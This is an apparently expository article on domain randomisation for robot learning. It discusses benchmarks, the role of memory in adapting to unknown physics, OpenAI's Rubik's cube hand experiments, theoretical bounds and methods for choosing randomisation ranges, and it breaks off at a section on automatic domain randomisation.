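Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often train and test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The standard test closely resembles the training tasks, and good policies succeed on it more than 90% of the time.

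*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. It reports that success fell from over 90% to 0.0% and concludes that the policies had memorised sequences of movements and the layout of the training scenes.

A larger test gives less drastic results. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 altered tasks, which vary the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the arrangement of objects. Several 2026 papers report results for policies that trained only on the original tasks:

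- In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials succeeded in 80.03% of the altered ones.
- In *StellaVLA* (2026), a policy that receives a demonstration of the task as part of its input averaged 85.1%. It beat a similar policy by 23.5 points when the camera moved but by only 0.1 points when the objects moved, because the demonstration then showed them in the wrong places.
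- In *Leap-VLA* (2026), a policy averaged 69.2%, falling from 80.4% on the easiest alterations to 53.3% on the hardest. It managed 77.2% with a moved camera but only 53.5% with different lighting. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images.

These tests all use conditions outside those the policies trained on. They measure how overspecialised the policies are, but they don't show whether more varied training would help, because they don't compare otherwise identical policies trained with different amounts of variety.

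Training data may look varied but lack the variation needed to prevent overspecialisation. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that some block tasks in RoboTwin, another set of simulated robot tasks, have many differently worded instructions for one fixed goal. A policy can learn such a task without using the instruction to tell the blocks apart. *ManipScope* therefore adds 48 test scenes in which the policy must use the instruction to do this.

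*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) does vary the training. It improves a general robot policy by reinforcement learning, either on one object in a growing number of scenes or on a growing number of objects with one scene each. Adding objects made the policy better than the original on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. Adding scenes, even up to 16, hardly helped with unseen objects. This mostly fits Shah's rule, and adding objects may have helped with unseen scenes because it also varied the scenes.

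The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a policy trained to operate a cabinet using an exact digital copy succeeded every time in simulation but only 25% of the time in reality. Stronger randomisation raised real-world success to 55%, and training on "digital cousins", which are similar but not identical cabinets, raised it to 90%. Randomising the settings of one simulated cabinet still trains the policy on only one cabinet, whereas the cousins also varied the cabinet itself.

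## Does the agent learn to ignore the parameters or to identify them?

A policy can cope with random parameters in two ways. An *insensitive* policy behaves acceptably whatever the values are. For example, the network that found a cube by its shape was insensitive to colour. An *adaptive* policy works out the values from what happens during the episode and changes its behaviour to suit them.

Adapting usually requires memory, because an agent can't tell how heavy a block is from a single look but can infer it from how the block moved after the last push. A *memory policy* bases its actions on the history of the episode, often using a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. A memoryless policy can still react to what it sees now, for example by nudging a puck back on course. But if its push was too weak for the friction, it will push just as weakly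 the next time it is in the same position.

### Two worlds and a hundred steps

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and takes place in one of two equally likely worlds. The agent is not told which world it is in. At each step it chooses one of three actions and sees the reward.

| Action | Reward in the first world | Reward in the second world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
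| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Without memory, the agent does best by always choosing C, which earns 70 in either world. Always choosing A earns 100 in the first world and nothing in the second, an average of 50. Always choosing B also averages 50. Mixing the actions at random doesn't help, because each A or B pulls the average below the 0.7 per step that C earns.

An agent with memory can try A once. If A gives a reward of 1, the agent is in the first world and keeps choosing A, for a total of 100. If A gives no reward, the agent switches to B and gets 99 from the remaining steps. The average is 99.5.

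C is not the best action in either world. The memoryless agent chooses it only because it can't act on the difference between them. Randomisation can produce overcautious policies in the same way. A robot that may be on ice or concrete, and can't remember whether its last step slipped, may learn to shuffle everywhere, even on concrete after a hundred firm steps. More training won't fix this, because shuffling is the best a memoryless policy can do over that range of floors.

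The value of memory depends on how long the episode lasts. In an episode of H steps, trying A and then committing earns H − 0.5 on average, while C earns 0.7H. With one step, C is better. With two, experimenting earns slightly more (1.5 against 1.4), and the gap grows with every further step.

Experimenting is also worthwhile only if mistakes do little enough harm. Suppose the wrong risky action (A in the second world or B in the first) loses x points instead of scoring nothing, perhaps because the robot damages something. Trying A first then averages (199 − x)/2 points, which beats 70 only if x is below 59. If x is above 59, even an agent with memory should play safe and always choose C, and it will never find out which world it is in, because C scores the same in both.

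An agent loses nothing by ignoring the parameters when the same behaviour is best in every world. If C gave a reward of 1 in both worlds, the agent would have no reason to identify which one it was in. The same is true of random colours when a network only has to locate a cube. Physical parameters usually affect which behaviour is best, since a heavy block needs a harder push than a light one.

### Testing the Rubik's cube hand for adaptation

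After Dactyl, OpenAI trained the same model of robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Existing software computed the moves, and the policy carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy trained entirely in simulation, with simulator parameters drawn from ranges that widened automatically as it improved. Its weights were fixed after training, so it could adapt to the real hand only through its recurrent memory of 1,024 units.

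OpenAI's announcement *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) offers a hypothesis about why such a policy would learn to adapt. A network of limited size can't store a separate solution for every simulated world, and no single robust policy works in all of them, so training pushes the network towards a general procedure for adjusting to whatever world it is in. OpenAI calls this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The hypothesis depends on both conditions. For example, if one policy did well in every world without adjusting, training would not favour anything more complicated.

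In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested for adaptation by running the policy through 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each. An adaptive policy should get faster during a trial as it gathers information, and slow down again if something makes that information useless. In undisturbed trials, the first flip took 5 to 6 seconds, and later flips got steadily quicker before levelling off at about 4 seconds. Failures were also much more common early in a trial. The team then repeated the trials with a disturbance after the 10th flip and another after the 30th.

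| Disturbance | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wipe the policy's memory but leave the physics alone | Flips slowed sharply, then sped up again; failures stayed close to zero |
| Redraw the physical parameters but keep the memory | Flips slowed, then sped up again; failures rose more than after a memory wipe |
| Disable one of the hand's joints at random | Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer |

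In the recovery curves, Akkaya and colleagues averaged flip times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. The timing results therefore cover the same worlds throughout, but only those in which the policy succeeded. If difficult worlds had dropped out of the average along the way, a policy that never adapted would have seemed to improve, because only easy worlds would have been left by the later flips. The failure curves have to include trials that ended early, so part of the decline in failures may come from difficult worlds dropping out.

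Wiping the memory is the most informative test because it leaves the hand, the cube and the physics unchanged. The improvement over the first few flips is harder to interpret, because each trial began with the cube in a random position and by the tenth flip the hand had worked it into a better one. Wiping the memory slowed flips by much less than the difference between the first flip and later ones, so the awkward starting position seems to explain much of the initial slowness.

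In its post, OpenAI reports that the real hand was much more likely to fail during its first few moves and attributes this to the policy still adapting to the physical world. But in simulation, a policy with an empty memory and a well-placed cube hardly ever failed, so the cube's starting position may explain many of the real hand's early failures too.

The higher failure rate after redrawing the physics suggests that wrong information can be worse than none. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy kept choosing actions that suited the old physics. The broken-joint results also suggest this, since policies that lost a joint partway through never quite caught up with those that had lacked it from the start. Perhaps their memory had partly settled on a wrong estimate of the hand, or perhaps the policies that started with a broken joint were ahead only because they had at least ten more flips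 to learn about it. Even the policies that started with a broken joint never performed as well as those with a working hand.

### Reading the policy's memory

A memory wipe shows that the policy uses its memory, but not what it stores there. The memory may hold ordinary information. For instance, the policy's inputs include the cube's position but not its speed, so it would need to remember earlier positions to know how fast the cube is moving.

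Akkaya and colleagues therefore trained a second, very small network to predict, from the numbers in the policy's memory at one moment, whether a particular physical parameter was above or below its average value. They then tested this network in simulated worlds with newly drawn parameters. The policy itself had not been trained to report these parameters.

At the start of an episode, the small network did little better than guessing. Within a few seconds, it could tell a large cube from a small one more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy on the cube's mass stayed between about 50% and 60%. A policy trained only to turn a solid block stored more information about mass. The team suggests this is because that policy tosses the block around, while the Rubik's cube policy moves more deliberately.

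The policy's estimate of the cube's size was fairly rough. In another test, the small network predicted which of eight equal size bands the cube fell into. A blind guess leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than 5 seconds, then levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bands. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act well, although the small network may also have failed to recover some of what was stored.

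Among four policies for turning a block, the small network predicted the block's size more accurately from the memories of those trained with wider randomisation. Its accuracy after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83% for the one with the widest, as OpenAI's hypothesis predicts. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training.

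Together, the two results make a strong case that the policy was adaptive, though neither is enough alone. The policy may not use a parameter that can be read from its memory, and it may slow down after a memory wipe because it lost information about something other than physics. The team didn't train a memoryless policy for comparison, so the results don't show how much worse one would have been. The puck-pushing experiment did include a memoryless policy, which succeeded less often on the real arm than the policy with memory.

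The evidence from the real hand is more anecdotal, because the team did not count successes. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained under any of these conditions, but it could still make several moves under each. The team also noticed that the hand was more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on one face for a long time. They suggest that the policy had by then "forgotten" how the cube moves, because the cube had stayed almost still for several seconds.

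### A theory of randomisation with memory

The two-world example is a small case of the model in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). The model represents a simulator with adjustable parameters as a set of *Markov decision processes*, one for each setting. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. At the start of each episode, the training program draws one process at random and keeps it until the episode ends. The model is called a *latent* Markov decision process because the agent sees the state but not which process it is in.

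Domain randomization again looks for the policy with the best average reward over the set. Here every world is equally likely, and the policy may use the whole history of the episode. The sim-to-real gap is defined as before, except that the real world is now one of the simulated worlds. The paper studies how quickly the gap can grow with H, the number of steps in an episode. A policy that never adapts may lose a fixed amount at every step, so its gap can be proportional to H. In the two-world example, always choosing C loses 0.3H, while trying A and then committing never loses more than 1.

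| Conditions | How the gap of the best randomised policy grows |
|---|---|
| Finitely many worlds, all clearly different; every state reachable | At most about log³(H) |
| Finitely many worlds, some perhaps almost identical; every state reachable | At most about √H |
| A continuous range of worlds that is smooth near the real one; every state reachable | At most about √H |
| Some states may be unreachable | In the worst case, in proportion to H |
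| A large set of worlds without smoothness | In the worst case, in proportion to H |

The two √H results also contain logarithmic factors, which grow slowly. If the gap grows like √H, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. The paper also proves that for any policy, there is some set of worlds, and some choice of the real one among them, for which the gap is at least of order √H.

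### Why the best average policy must do well in the real world

Nobody knows what the policy with the highest average reward does, so the proof compares it with a simpler one. Suppose we can design a policy whose gap is at most G in each of M worlds. Its gaps then add up to at most MG. The domain randomization policy has the highest average reward, so its gaps can't add up to more than that. No gap is negative, so none can exceed the total, and the gap in the real world is at most MG.

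When the worlds are clearly different, the comparison policy visits the states where they behave differently, rules out the worlds that don't fit what it observes, and then follows the best strategy for the one that is left. If two worlds are almost identical, it may never tell them apart, so it instead uses a method from the theory of exploration that keeps learning while earning reward, and its losses grow only like √H.

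The theorem therefore guarantees that the randomised policy will do nearly as well as one that identifies the world, but not that the randomised policy itself identifies it. The guarantee depends on the policy having memory, because a memoryless policy can incur a loss at every step, as in the two-world example.

These results show how the gap grows with episode length but give little information about its size. If there are ten worlds and the agent can get between any two states in about ten steps, the √H bound, leaving out its unknown constant, falls below the worst possible loss only when an episode lasts more than about 1.7 million steps. A full run of 50 block rotations on Dactyl could last at most about 48,000 steps. The log³(H) result isn't smaller than the √H one at realistic lengths. At 10,000 steps, log³(H) is about 780 and √H is 100.

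### What the theory assumes

Everything else depends on the assumption that the real world is one of the simulated ones. This is the strictest form of coverage, because some setting of the parameters has to reproduce the real machine exactly or, if the range is continuous, a nearby setting has to be almost as good. The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that engineers calibrate their simulators before randomising them. But no setting of Dactyl's simulator could represent soft rubber fingertips, so the theorem doesn't apply to that hand. A policy that identifies the closest simulated world may still do well on it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

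A policy could also be designed to stop when it reaches an unfamiliar state. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this for policies that imitate an expert. Their method compares the policy with several others that fit the training demonstrations equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. It can guarantee a small loss before stopping even if the new world's physics is completely different. But unlike ordinary domain randomization, it needs recordings of the states that the expert passes through in the new world.

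**Every state is reachable from every other** within some limited average number of steps. This rules out mistakes that the agent can't undo. For example, suppose an agent faces two identical doors, one leading to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step and the other to an empty room with no exit. The worlds differ only in which door leads to which room. Any policy has at least a 50% chance of being trapped in at least one of the worlds, so its expected loss there is at least about H/2. Memory doesn't help because the agent learns which door is which only after going through one. The paper suggests that moving a robot arm around satisfies the assumption. Dactyl's task doesn't, since dropping the block ended the episode.

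**The worlds are clearly different.** Only the log³(H) result needs this assumption. Any two worlds must have at least one state and action for which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ. Smaller differences take more trials to detect, and the bound grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁴, so halving δ makes it at least 16 times larger. A difference that is hard to detect may not affect the reward much, which is why the √H results don't need this assumption.

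**Nearby worlds give similar results.** When parameters vary continuously, this smoothness assumption replaces the assumption of a finite list of worlds. If friction can take any value in an interval, the chance of drawing exactly the true value is zero. The policy's reward must therefore change only gradually near the true value, and training must have some chance of drawing a value close to it. The guarantee weakens as that chance shrinks.

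The model also assumes that the agent observes the state perfectly and that training finds the best policy. Real robots have noisy sensors, and no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy for a large neural network. The theory shows what randomisation with memory could achieve when its assumptions hold, but a particular trained policy may perform much worse.

### Linear control without memory

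A memoryless policy can also do well if the range is narrow enough. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove this for a standard problem in control theory. The state x and the control input u are lists of numbers, and the next state is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

where w is random noise and nobody knows the matrices A and B exactly. The controller pays a cost for letting the state drift away from zero and another for using large inputs. It always applies the same rule, u = Kx, so it can't learn anything during an episode.

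The engineers first run N experiments on the real system and use them to estimate A and B. They can then choose K in three ways. *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as exact. *Robust control* chooses the K with the lowest worst-case cost over all values plausible given the data. Domain randomization draws values from the same plausible region and chooses the K with the lowest average cost.

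A simple example in the paper has a single state that grows by 5% at every step unless the controller acts, so A is 1.05. B is 1, and large inputs are heavily penalized. Suppose experiments estimate A as 1.01. A controller designed for this estimate uses K = −0.0424, which is too weak to stop the growth. The state still grows by about 0.8% per step, so a small disturbance doubles in about 92 steps.

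A stronger controller can stabilise every system with A between 0.3 and 1.8. Designing for the top of the range, for example, gives a K of about −1.24. This policy is completely insensitive to A, since it uses the same K for every system. On the true system, its control cost would be about 14 times that of the ideal controller, nearly all of it from large inputs. Neither robust control nor domain randomization would have to choose this K, but it shows how much worse a fixed rule can perform when it also has to stabilise systems very different from the real one.

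Fujinami and colleagues avoid most of this loss by shrinking the plausible region as data comes in. They prove that the extra cost of domain randomization, compared with the ideal controller, then falls in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of experiments roughly halves it. Apart from a constant factor, this is the best rate any method can achieve, and certainty equivalence achieves it too. Their bound for robust control also falls as 1/N but is generally larger, and they suspect the difference reflects a real disadvantage of preparing for the worst case.

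Domain randomization should be most useful when there is little data, because the estimate is then least trustworthy. The evidence for this comes only from simulations. In 500 repetitions on a system with three state variables, domain randomization and robust control both achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization also did better than certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when there was little data. The researchers couldn't prove this advantage, and their bound for domain randomization needs more data before it applies than the one for certainty equivalence.

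In this problem, the engineers identify the parameters before they deploy the controller, whereas the Rubik's cube policy identified them while handling the cube. Either approach reduces the loss from having to suit many worlds at once. Both theories also assume that the randomized range covers the real system. Fujinami and colleagues choose a region that very probably contains the true system, and they leave open what happens if the real system isn't linear or the model is wrong in some other way. They regard robustness to such errors as a key reason for domain randomization's success in robotics, but their theory doesn't yet explain that robustness.

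### Adapting to new levels in games

A game-playing agent often doesn't need to identify the randomised parameter, because it can see it. OpenAI Five received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so it should have used the value but didn't need to infer it. The agent can't see how its opponents and teammates will behave, so it would help to identify that. The XLand agent that had to lead another player to a particular floor failed partly because it didn't experiment to find out how that player moved.

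The theory of latent Markov decision processes doesn't easily apply to unseen levels. It assumes that the agent has trained on every world in the set and is tested on one of them, but researchers deliberately choose test levels the agent hasn't trained on. Assuming smoothness doesn't help, because levels with neighbouring seeds may have nothing in common.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a different reason why unseen levels should reward adaptation. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of the maps in new zoos correctly,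 it would do better to look through the windows there, even though this was never the best strategy in training.

Nothing in the new zoo is hidden, since the map gives the answer. The robot is uncertain because a limited number of training zoos doesn't determine how to read every possible map. Many ways of reading maps fit all the training examples and disagree about the next one. Ghosh and colleagues treat each of these as a different world that the robot might be in. If D is the training experience and P(m | D) is the probability of world m given that experience, the expected reward in the test is

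$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P(m\mid D)}\left[J_m(\pi)\right]$$

This has the same form as the domain randomization objective, but here the distribution represents what the agent hasn't yet learned. The equation holds if the agent's beliefs before training were reasonable. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

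The best policy in such a problem generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which world the agent is in. One of their proofs uses nearly the same construction as the two-world example, with two risky actions that each suit one world and a safe action that is best in neither. The best memoryless policy always takes the safe action. Randomizing for generality therefore also involves uncertainty, because the agent doesn't know how a new level works, even if the designer knows every parameter of the game.

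### Guessing clothes and playing Procgen

To demonstrate the problem, Ghosh and colleagues turned image recognition into a game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to say which of ten types it is. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

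On new pictures, the trained agent either got the answer on its first guess or repeated the same wrong guess until the end. In training, its first guess had been right, so it had no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. One alternative agent guessed at random after its first mistake, and another worked through the labels from most to least likely. Both did as well as the trained agent on the training pictures and better on new ones.

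To see how large the difference can be in a simpler case, suppose the agent has narrowed a picture down to two labels and gives one of them an 80% chance of being right.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | 4 |
| Guess at random each time, choosing the likelier label two-thirds of the time | 0.8 |
| Guess the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |

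The random strategy is the best one for an agent without memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which gives odds of two to one here. Randomness partly makes up for the lack of memory because the agent eventually tries something else. This may help explain why less predictable behaviour improved results on new CoinRun levels. But the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is. It should move confidently through a maze like those it trained on and explore at random in an unfamiliar one. An entropy bonus encourages randomness regardless of this uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can fail badly.

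LEEP, a practical method tested on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the levels. Where the policies agree, the levels probably provide enough information to choose the right action, and where they disagree, the agent should be less sure. A penalty discourages needless disagreement. The final policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

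On new levels, LEEP clearly beat a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus in three of the games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in the fourth, BigFish. LEEP's generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 training levels in Maze, the standard agent got worse at new levels as it trained and ended up below the random policy it started from, which didn't happen to LEEP. Training several policies without the penalty helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from having four networks.

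The researchers picked these games because earlier work had found large gaps in them, so the method may help less elsewhere. LEEP's policies are also memoryless, so its results show that an agent can benefit from allowing for its own uncertainty, but not that it identifies anything during an episode. Remembering past guesses does help in the clothing game, but the researchers wrote the elimination rule rather than having the agent learn it. A more direct test would train otherwise identical agents with and without memory on a few hundred levels, then wipe the memory partway through a new level, as OpenAI did with the cube.

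## How should the ranges be chosen for each use?

Ranges that deal with uncertainty should depend on what the designer knows about the real system. If an engineer measures the table in the puck example and finds that its friction is close to 0.2, a narrower range will probably make the robot more accurate. OpenAI knew every Dota hero's starting health exactly but still had a reason to vary it, which was to prevent overspecialisation. Ranges chosen for that purpose should depend on how much variation the agent can still learn from.

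### Measuring the robot first

In system identification, engineers usually give the real and simulated machines the same commands and adjust the simulator until the two move alike, as they did for Dactyl. For the hand that solved a Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues found that adjusting parameters wasn't enough. When a real finger bent, the middle joint moved before the end joint, but in the simulator both joints moved by about the same amount. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger except the thumb and calibrated the new model. Policies trained with it performed significantly better.

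A measurement can identify only the parameters that affect it. The puck's stopping distance, v²/2μg, doesn't depend on its mass, so measuring it over many flicks would give a good estimate of the friction but no information about the mass. If the robot later has to push the puck, the mass will matter. The engineer should then narrow the range for friction and keep a wide one for mass, or weigh the puck.

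### Fitting the ranges to real runs

Some things are hard to measure one parameter at a time. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, had a robot arm swing a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole. Their method, SimOpt, doesn't require anyone to measure the rope. It adjusts the whole distribution of parameters by comparing complete runs:

1. Train a policy in simulation on the current distribution.
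2. Run it a few times on the real robot and record what the robot observes.
3. Run the same policy in the simulator with many different parameter settings.
4. Score each setting by how far its observations are from the real ones.
5. Shift the distribution towards the settings that match best, and return to step 1.

If φ stands for the numbers that define the distribution, such as its mean and spread, and D measures the difference between a simulated run τ_ξ and a real run τ_real, each update looks for

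$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\left[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\right]$$

without moving too far from the previous distribution. The limit is there because the policy learned from the old distribution, and its behaviour in very different worlds would be a poor guide.

In the peg task, the robot observed its joint angles and the peg's position. The method doesn't have to calculate a reward in the real world, which is useful when part of the reward is hard to observe. Chebotar and colleagues report reliable transfer after a small number of real trials, both in the peg task and in a task where a different arm opened a cabinet drawer. In simulated tests, policies also transferred better when the distribution started fairly narrow and then moved than when it stayed fixed.

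This objective rewards a good match but not variety. An average can't be lower than its lowest value, so with unlimited updates the best distribution would put all its weight on the closest-matching setting. How much randomisation remains depends on the starting spread, the size of the updates and when the engineers stop.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, argue that matching the robot's observations is only a proxy for what engineers want, which is a policy that performs well. They choose the distribution by that test directly:

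$$\max_{\phi}\ J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

The expression on the right is ordinary domain randomization, which produces a policy θ*(φ) for each candidate distribution. The expression on the left picks the distribution whose policy performs best in the real world. This takes a lot of time and computation, because each candidate requires a full training run and then a test on the target system.

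Vuong and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking machines, using a second simulator in place of the real world. The chosen distributions improved the policies' scores by an average of 102% for one machine and 80% for the other, over five repetitions each. The smallest improvements were 28% and 19%. These gains are relative to a crude starting point, in which every parameter had a variance of 1 regardless of its units, so they don't show that the method beats careful measurement. The researchers left tests on a real robot for future work.

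A distribution chosen for its performance needn't be an accurate belief about the parameter. Suppose the table's true friction is 0.2. Training on values spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.275 gives the ideal launch speed for that table, although the midpoint of this range is 0.2125. Many other ranges give the same speed, so the engineer can learn from the score that a range works for this flick, but not what the friction is. The same range may be a poor choice for a different task.

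### Learning the distribution from recorded data

Both methods need repeated runs on the target system, which can be slow or dangerous while the policy is still bad. *Offline domain randomization* uses a fixed set of recordings instead. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that chooses the distribution under which the recordings are most probable. Each recording consists of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. With N of them, the objective is

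$$\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\right]$$

P_ξ is the probability of the recorded outcome in a simulator with parameters ξ. The expectation averages this probability over the candidate distribution, a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and spread. A distribution scores badly if it makes any recorded outcome very unlikely. After the fit, training proceeds as usual, with parameters drawn from the fitted distribution.

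Their main theorem says that, as the number of recordings grows, the fitted mean approaches the true parameters and the fitted spread shrinks to zero. It requires that:

- some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly;
- the simulator's predictions change continuously with its parameters, which lie within known bounds;
- no candidate distribution treats a recorded outcome as almost impossible (they later relax this);
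- the recordings contain enough information to single out the true parameters.

Under a further smoothness condition, the estimate provably converges in a stronger sense. With probability 1, it eventually comes within any chosen distance of the truth and stays within that distance.

With enough informative data, randomisation disappears, as it should if uncertainty is the only reason for it. If the data is uninformative, the estimate narrows only to a set of settings that all explain the recordings equally well. For example, a recording of a thousand flicks would be compatible with any puck mass.

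The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the fitted spread can be misleading when there is little. Suppose an engineer measures the friction three times with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and gets 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21. These readings vary less than we would expect from the instrument's errors alone, so the likelihood is highest when the distribution has no spread and sits exactly at 0.20. But the average of three such readings has a standard error of about 0.012, so the true friction could plausibly be 0.18 or 0.22. The fitted spread measures only the variation that the simulator's own noise can't explain, so an engineer who wants the range to represent their remaining uncertainty about the friction has to widen it.

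If no setting of the simulator matches the real system, the fit approaches the distribution that best explains the recordings. Fickinger and colleagues bound the resulting loss, but their bound includes a term that grows with the square of the episode's length. For a 100-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is useful only if the fitted simulator's predictions are off by well under 1% everywhere.

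They also improve one of the bounds for randomisation with memory. When there are M clearly different worlds, the bound on the sim-to-real gap contains M³ log(H) instead of log³(H). Ruling out half of the candidate worlds before training therefore cuts the bound to about an eighth. The actual gap may shrink by less, but the theory is consistent with the practical advice to measure first.

Their paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites earlier work in which DROPO, a method with this objective, transferred better on standard benchmarks than uniform ranges and two other ways of fitting the ranges offline.

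### A walking robot that didn't need randomisation

If good measurements allow a narrow range, very good ones might allow a single fixed value for each parameter. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* on the Laikago, a four-legged robot. Earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion with the same model of robot, because their simulation-trained policies failed on it until they adapted using real data.

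Xie and colleagues trained policies to trot and pace with fixed physics, and the policies worked on the real robot straight away. The team then made conditions steadily harder, both in simulation and on the robot, and recorded the hardest conditions in which each policy could keep the robot on its feet for 10 seconds.

| Limit reached | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
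|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight carried | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay in the controls | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Lowest motor stiffness (normally 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Slope, walking up | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Slope, walking down | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulated figures are averages over three policies per gait, but the team tested only one policy per gait on the robot, for fear of breaking it. The real robot did much worse than the simulated one on upward slopes and when pacing with a load, so the simulator was far from perfect. But the errors that the policies had to handle were smaller than these limits. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is usually within 5% of the true value, and the real delay was usually under 4 milliseconds.

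The team points to two design differences to explain why the earlier policies failed. Its own policies received an estimate of the body's speed, which helps a robot stop itself drifting sideways, whereas the earlier ones received only raw sensor readings. The team also used much softer motors, with a stiffness of 40 instead of 220. When it trained policies without the speed estimate or with stiffer motors, randomising the physics wasn't enough to make them transfer reliably.

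The paper concludes that domain randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. It recommends first testing a policy in altered simulators to find which parameters cause problems, then randomising only those. Randomising a parameter that caused problems helped to close the gap, while randomising others made the policies more conservative and hardly any more robust.

This is good evidence against randomising everything by habit, but it covers one robot and fairly gentle gaits. The team expects that galloping or jumping might give different results. Training also included some variety, because random noise in the policies' actions pushed the robot into states it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

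*ASAP* (2025), a method for agile humanoid robots, corrects the simulator instead of widening its ranges. Engineers record the real robot's actions and movements, then replay the same actions in simulation, where the robot gradually departs from the recorded path. A neural network learns by reinforcement learning to add a correction Δaₜ to each recorded action aₜ, so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did:

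$$s_{t+1}=f^{\text{sim}}(s_t,\ a_t+\Delta a_t)$$

Here f^sim is the simulator's rule for computing the next state. The network's reward rises when the simulated body's position, rotation and speed match the recording, and falls when its corrections are large or abrupt. Policies can then train in the corrected simulator.

The learned correction can compensate for effects that have no parameter in the simulator, which ordinary system identification can't do. *ASAP*'s baselines include system identification and a network that corrects the next state instead of the action. Because the correction is learned from particular recorded movements, engineers have less reason to trust it for very different ones.

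### The case for wide ranges

Knowledge of a machine goes out of date when its hardware changes. Before working on the Rubik's cube, OpenAI's team changed several parts of the robot hand, including the rubber on its fingertips. When they ran Dactyl's old block-turning policy on the modified hand, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They then trained a new policy in the improved simulator with the old hand-set ranges, and it averaged only 2.7. Retuning the ranges was possible, but the original tuning had taken months.

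Some objects are also very hard to measure. A Rubik's cube has 26 visible pieces that press against each other, flex slightly and sometimes snap into line, and different brands behave differently. Akkaya and colleagues tuned their simulated cube only roughly, as a plausible starting point, and relied on randomisation for the rest. Peng's team also did little to calibrate the arm that pushed a puck, but training over wide ranges still produced a policy that worked.

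These successes are compatible with the Laikago results. The manufacturer's figure for the robot dog's body mass was usually within 5% of the true value, and the delay in its controls was short, whereas OpenAI's team saw no way to model the Rubik's cube accurately. The team still calibrated the hand carefully and found that this helped.

The policies also differed in memory, which affects how much a wide range hurts performance. The Laikago's controller had none, while the Rubik's cube policy could adjust during an episode and so had less need to act conservatively. This difference may explain part of the disagreement about wide ranges, although neither team tested it.

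### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI's replacement for hand-set ranges, *automatic domain randomization*, lets the policy's own performance decide how wide they should be. It works as follows:

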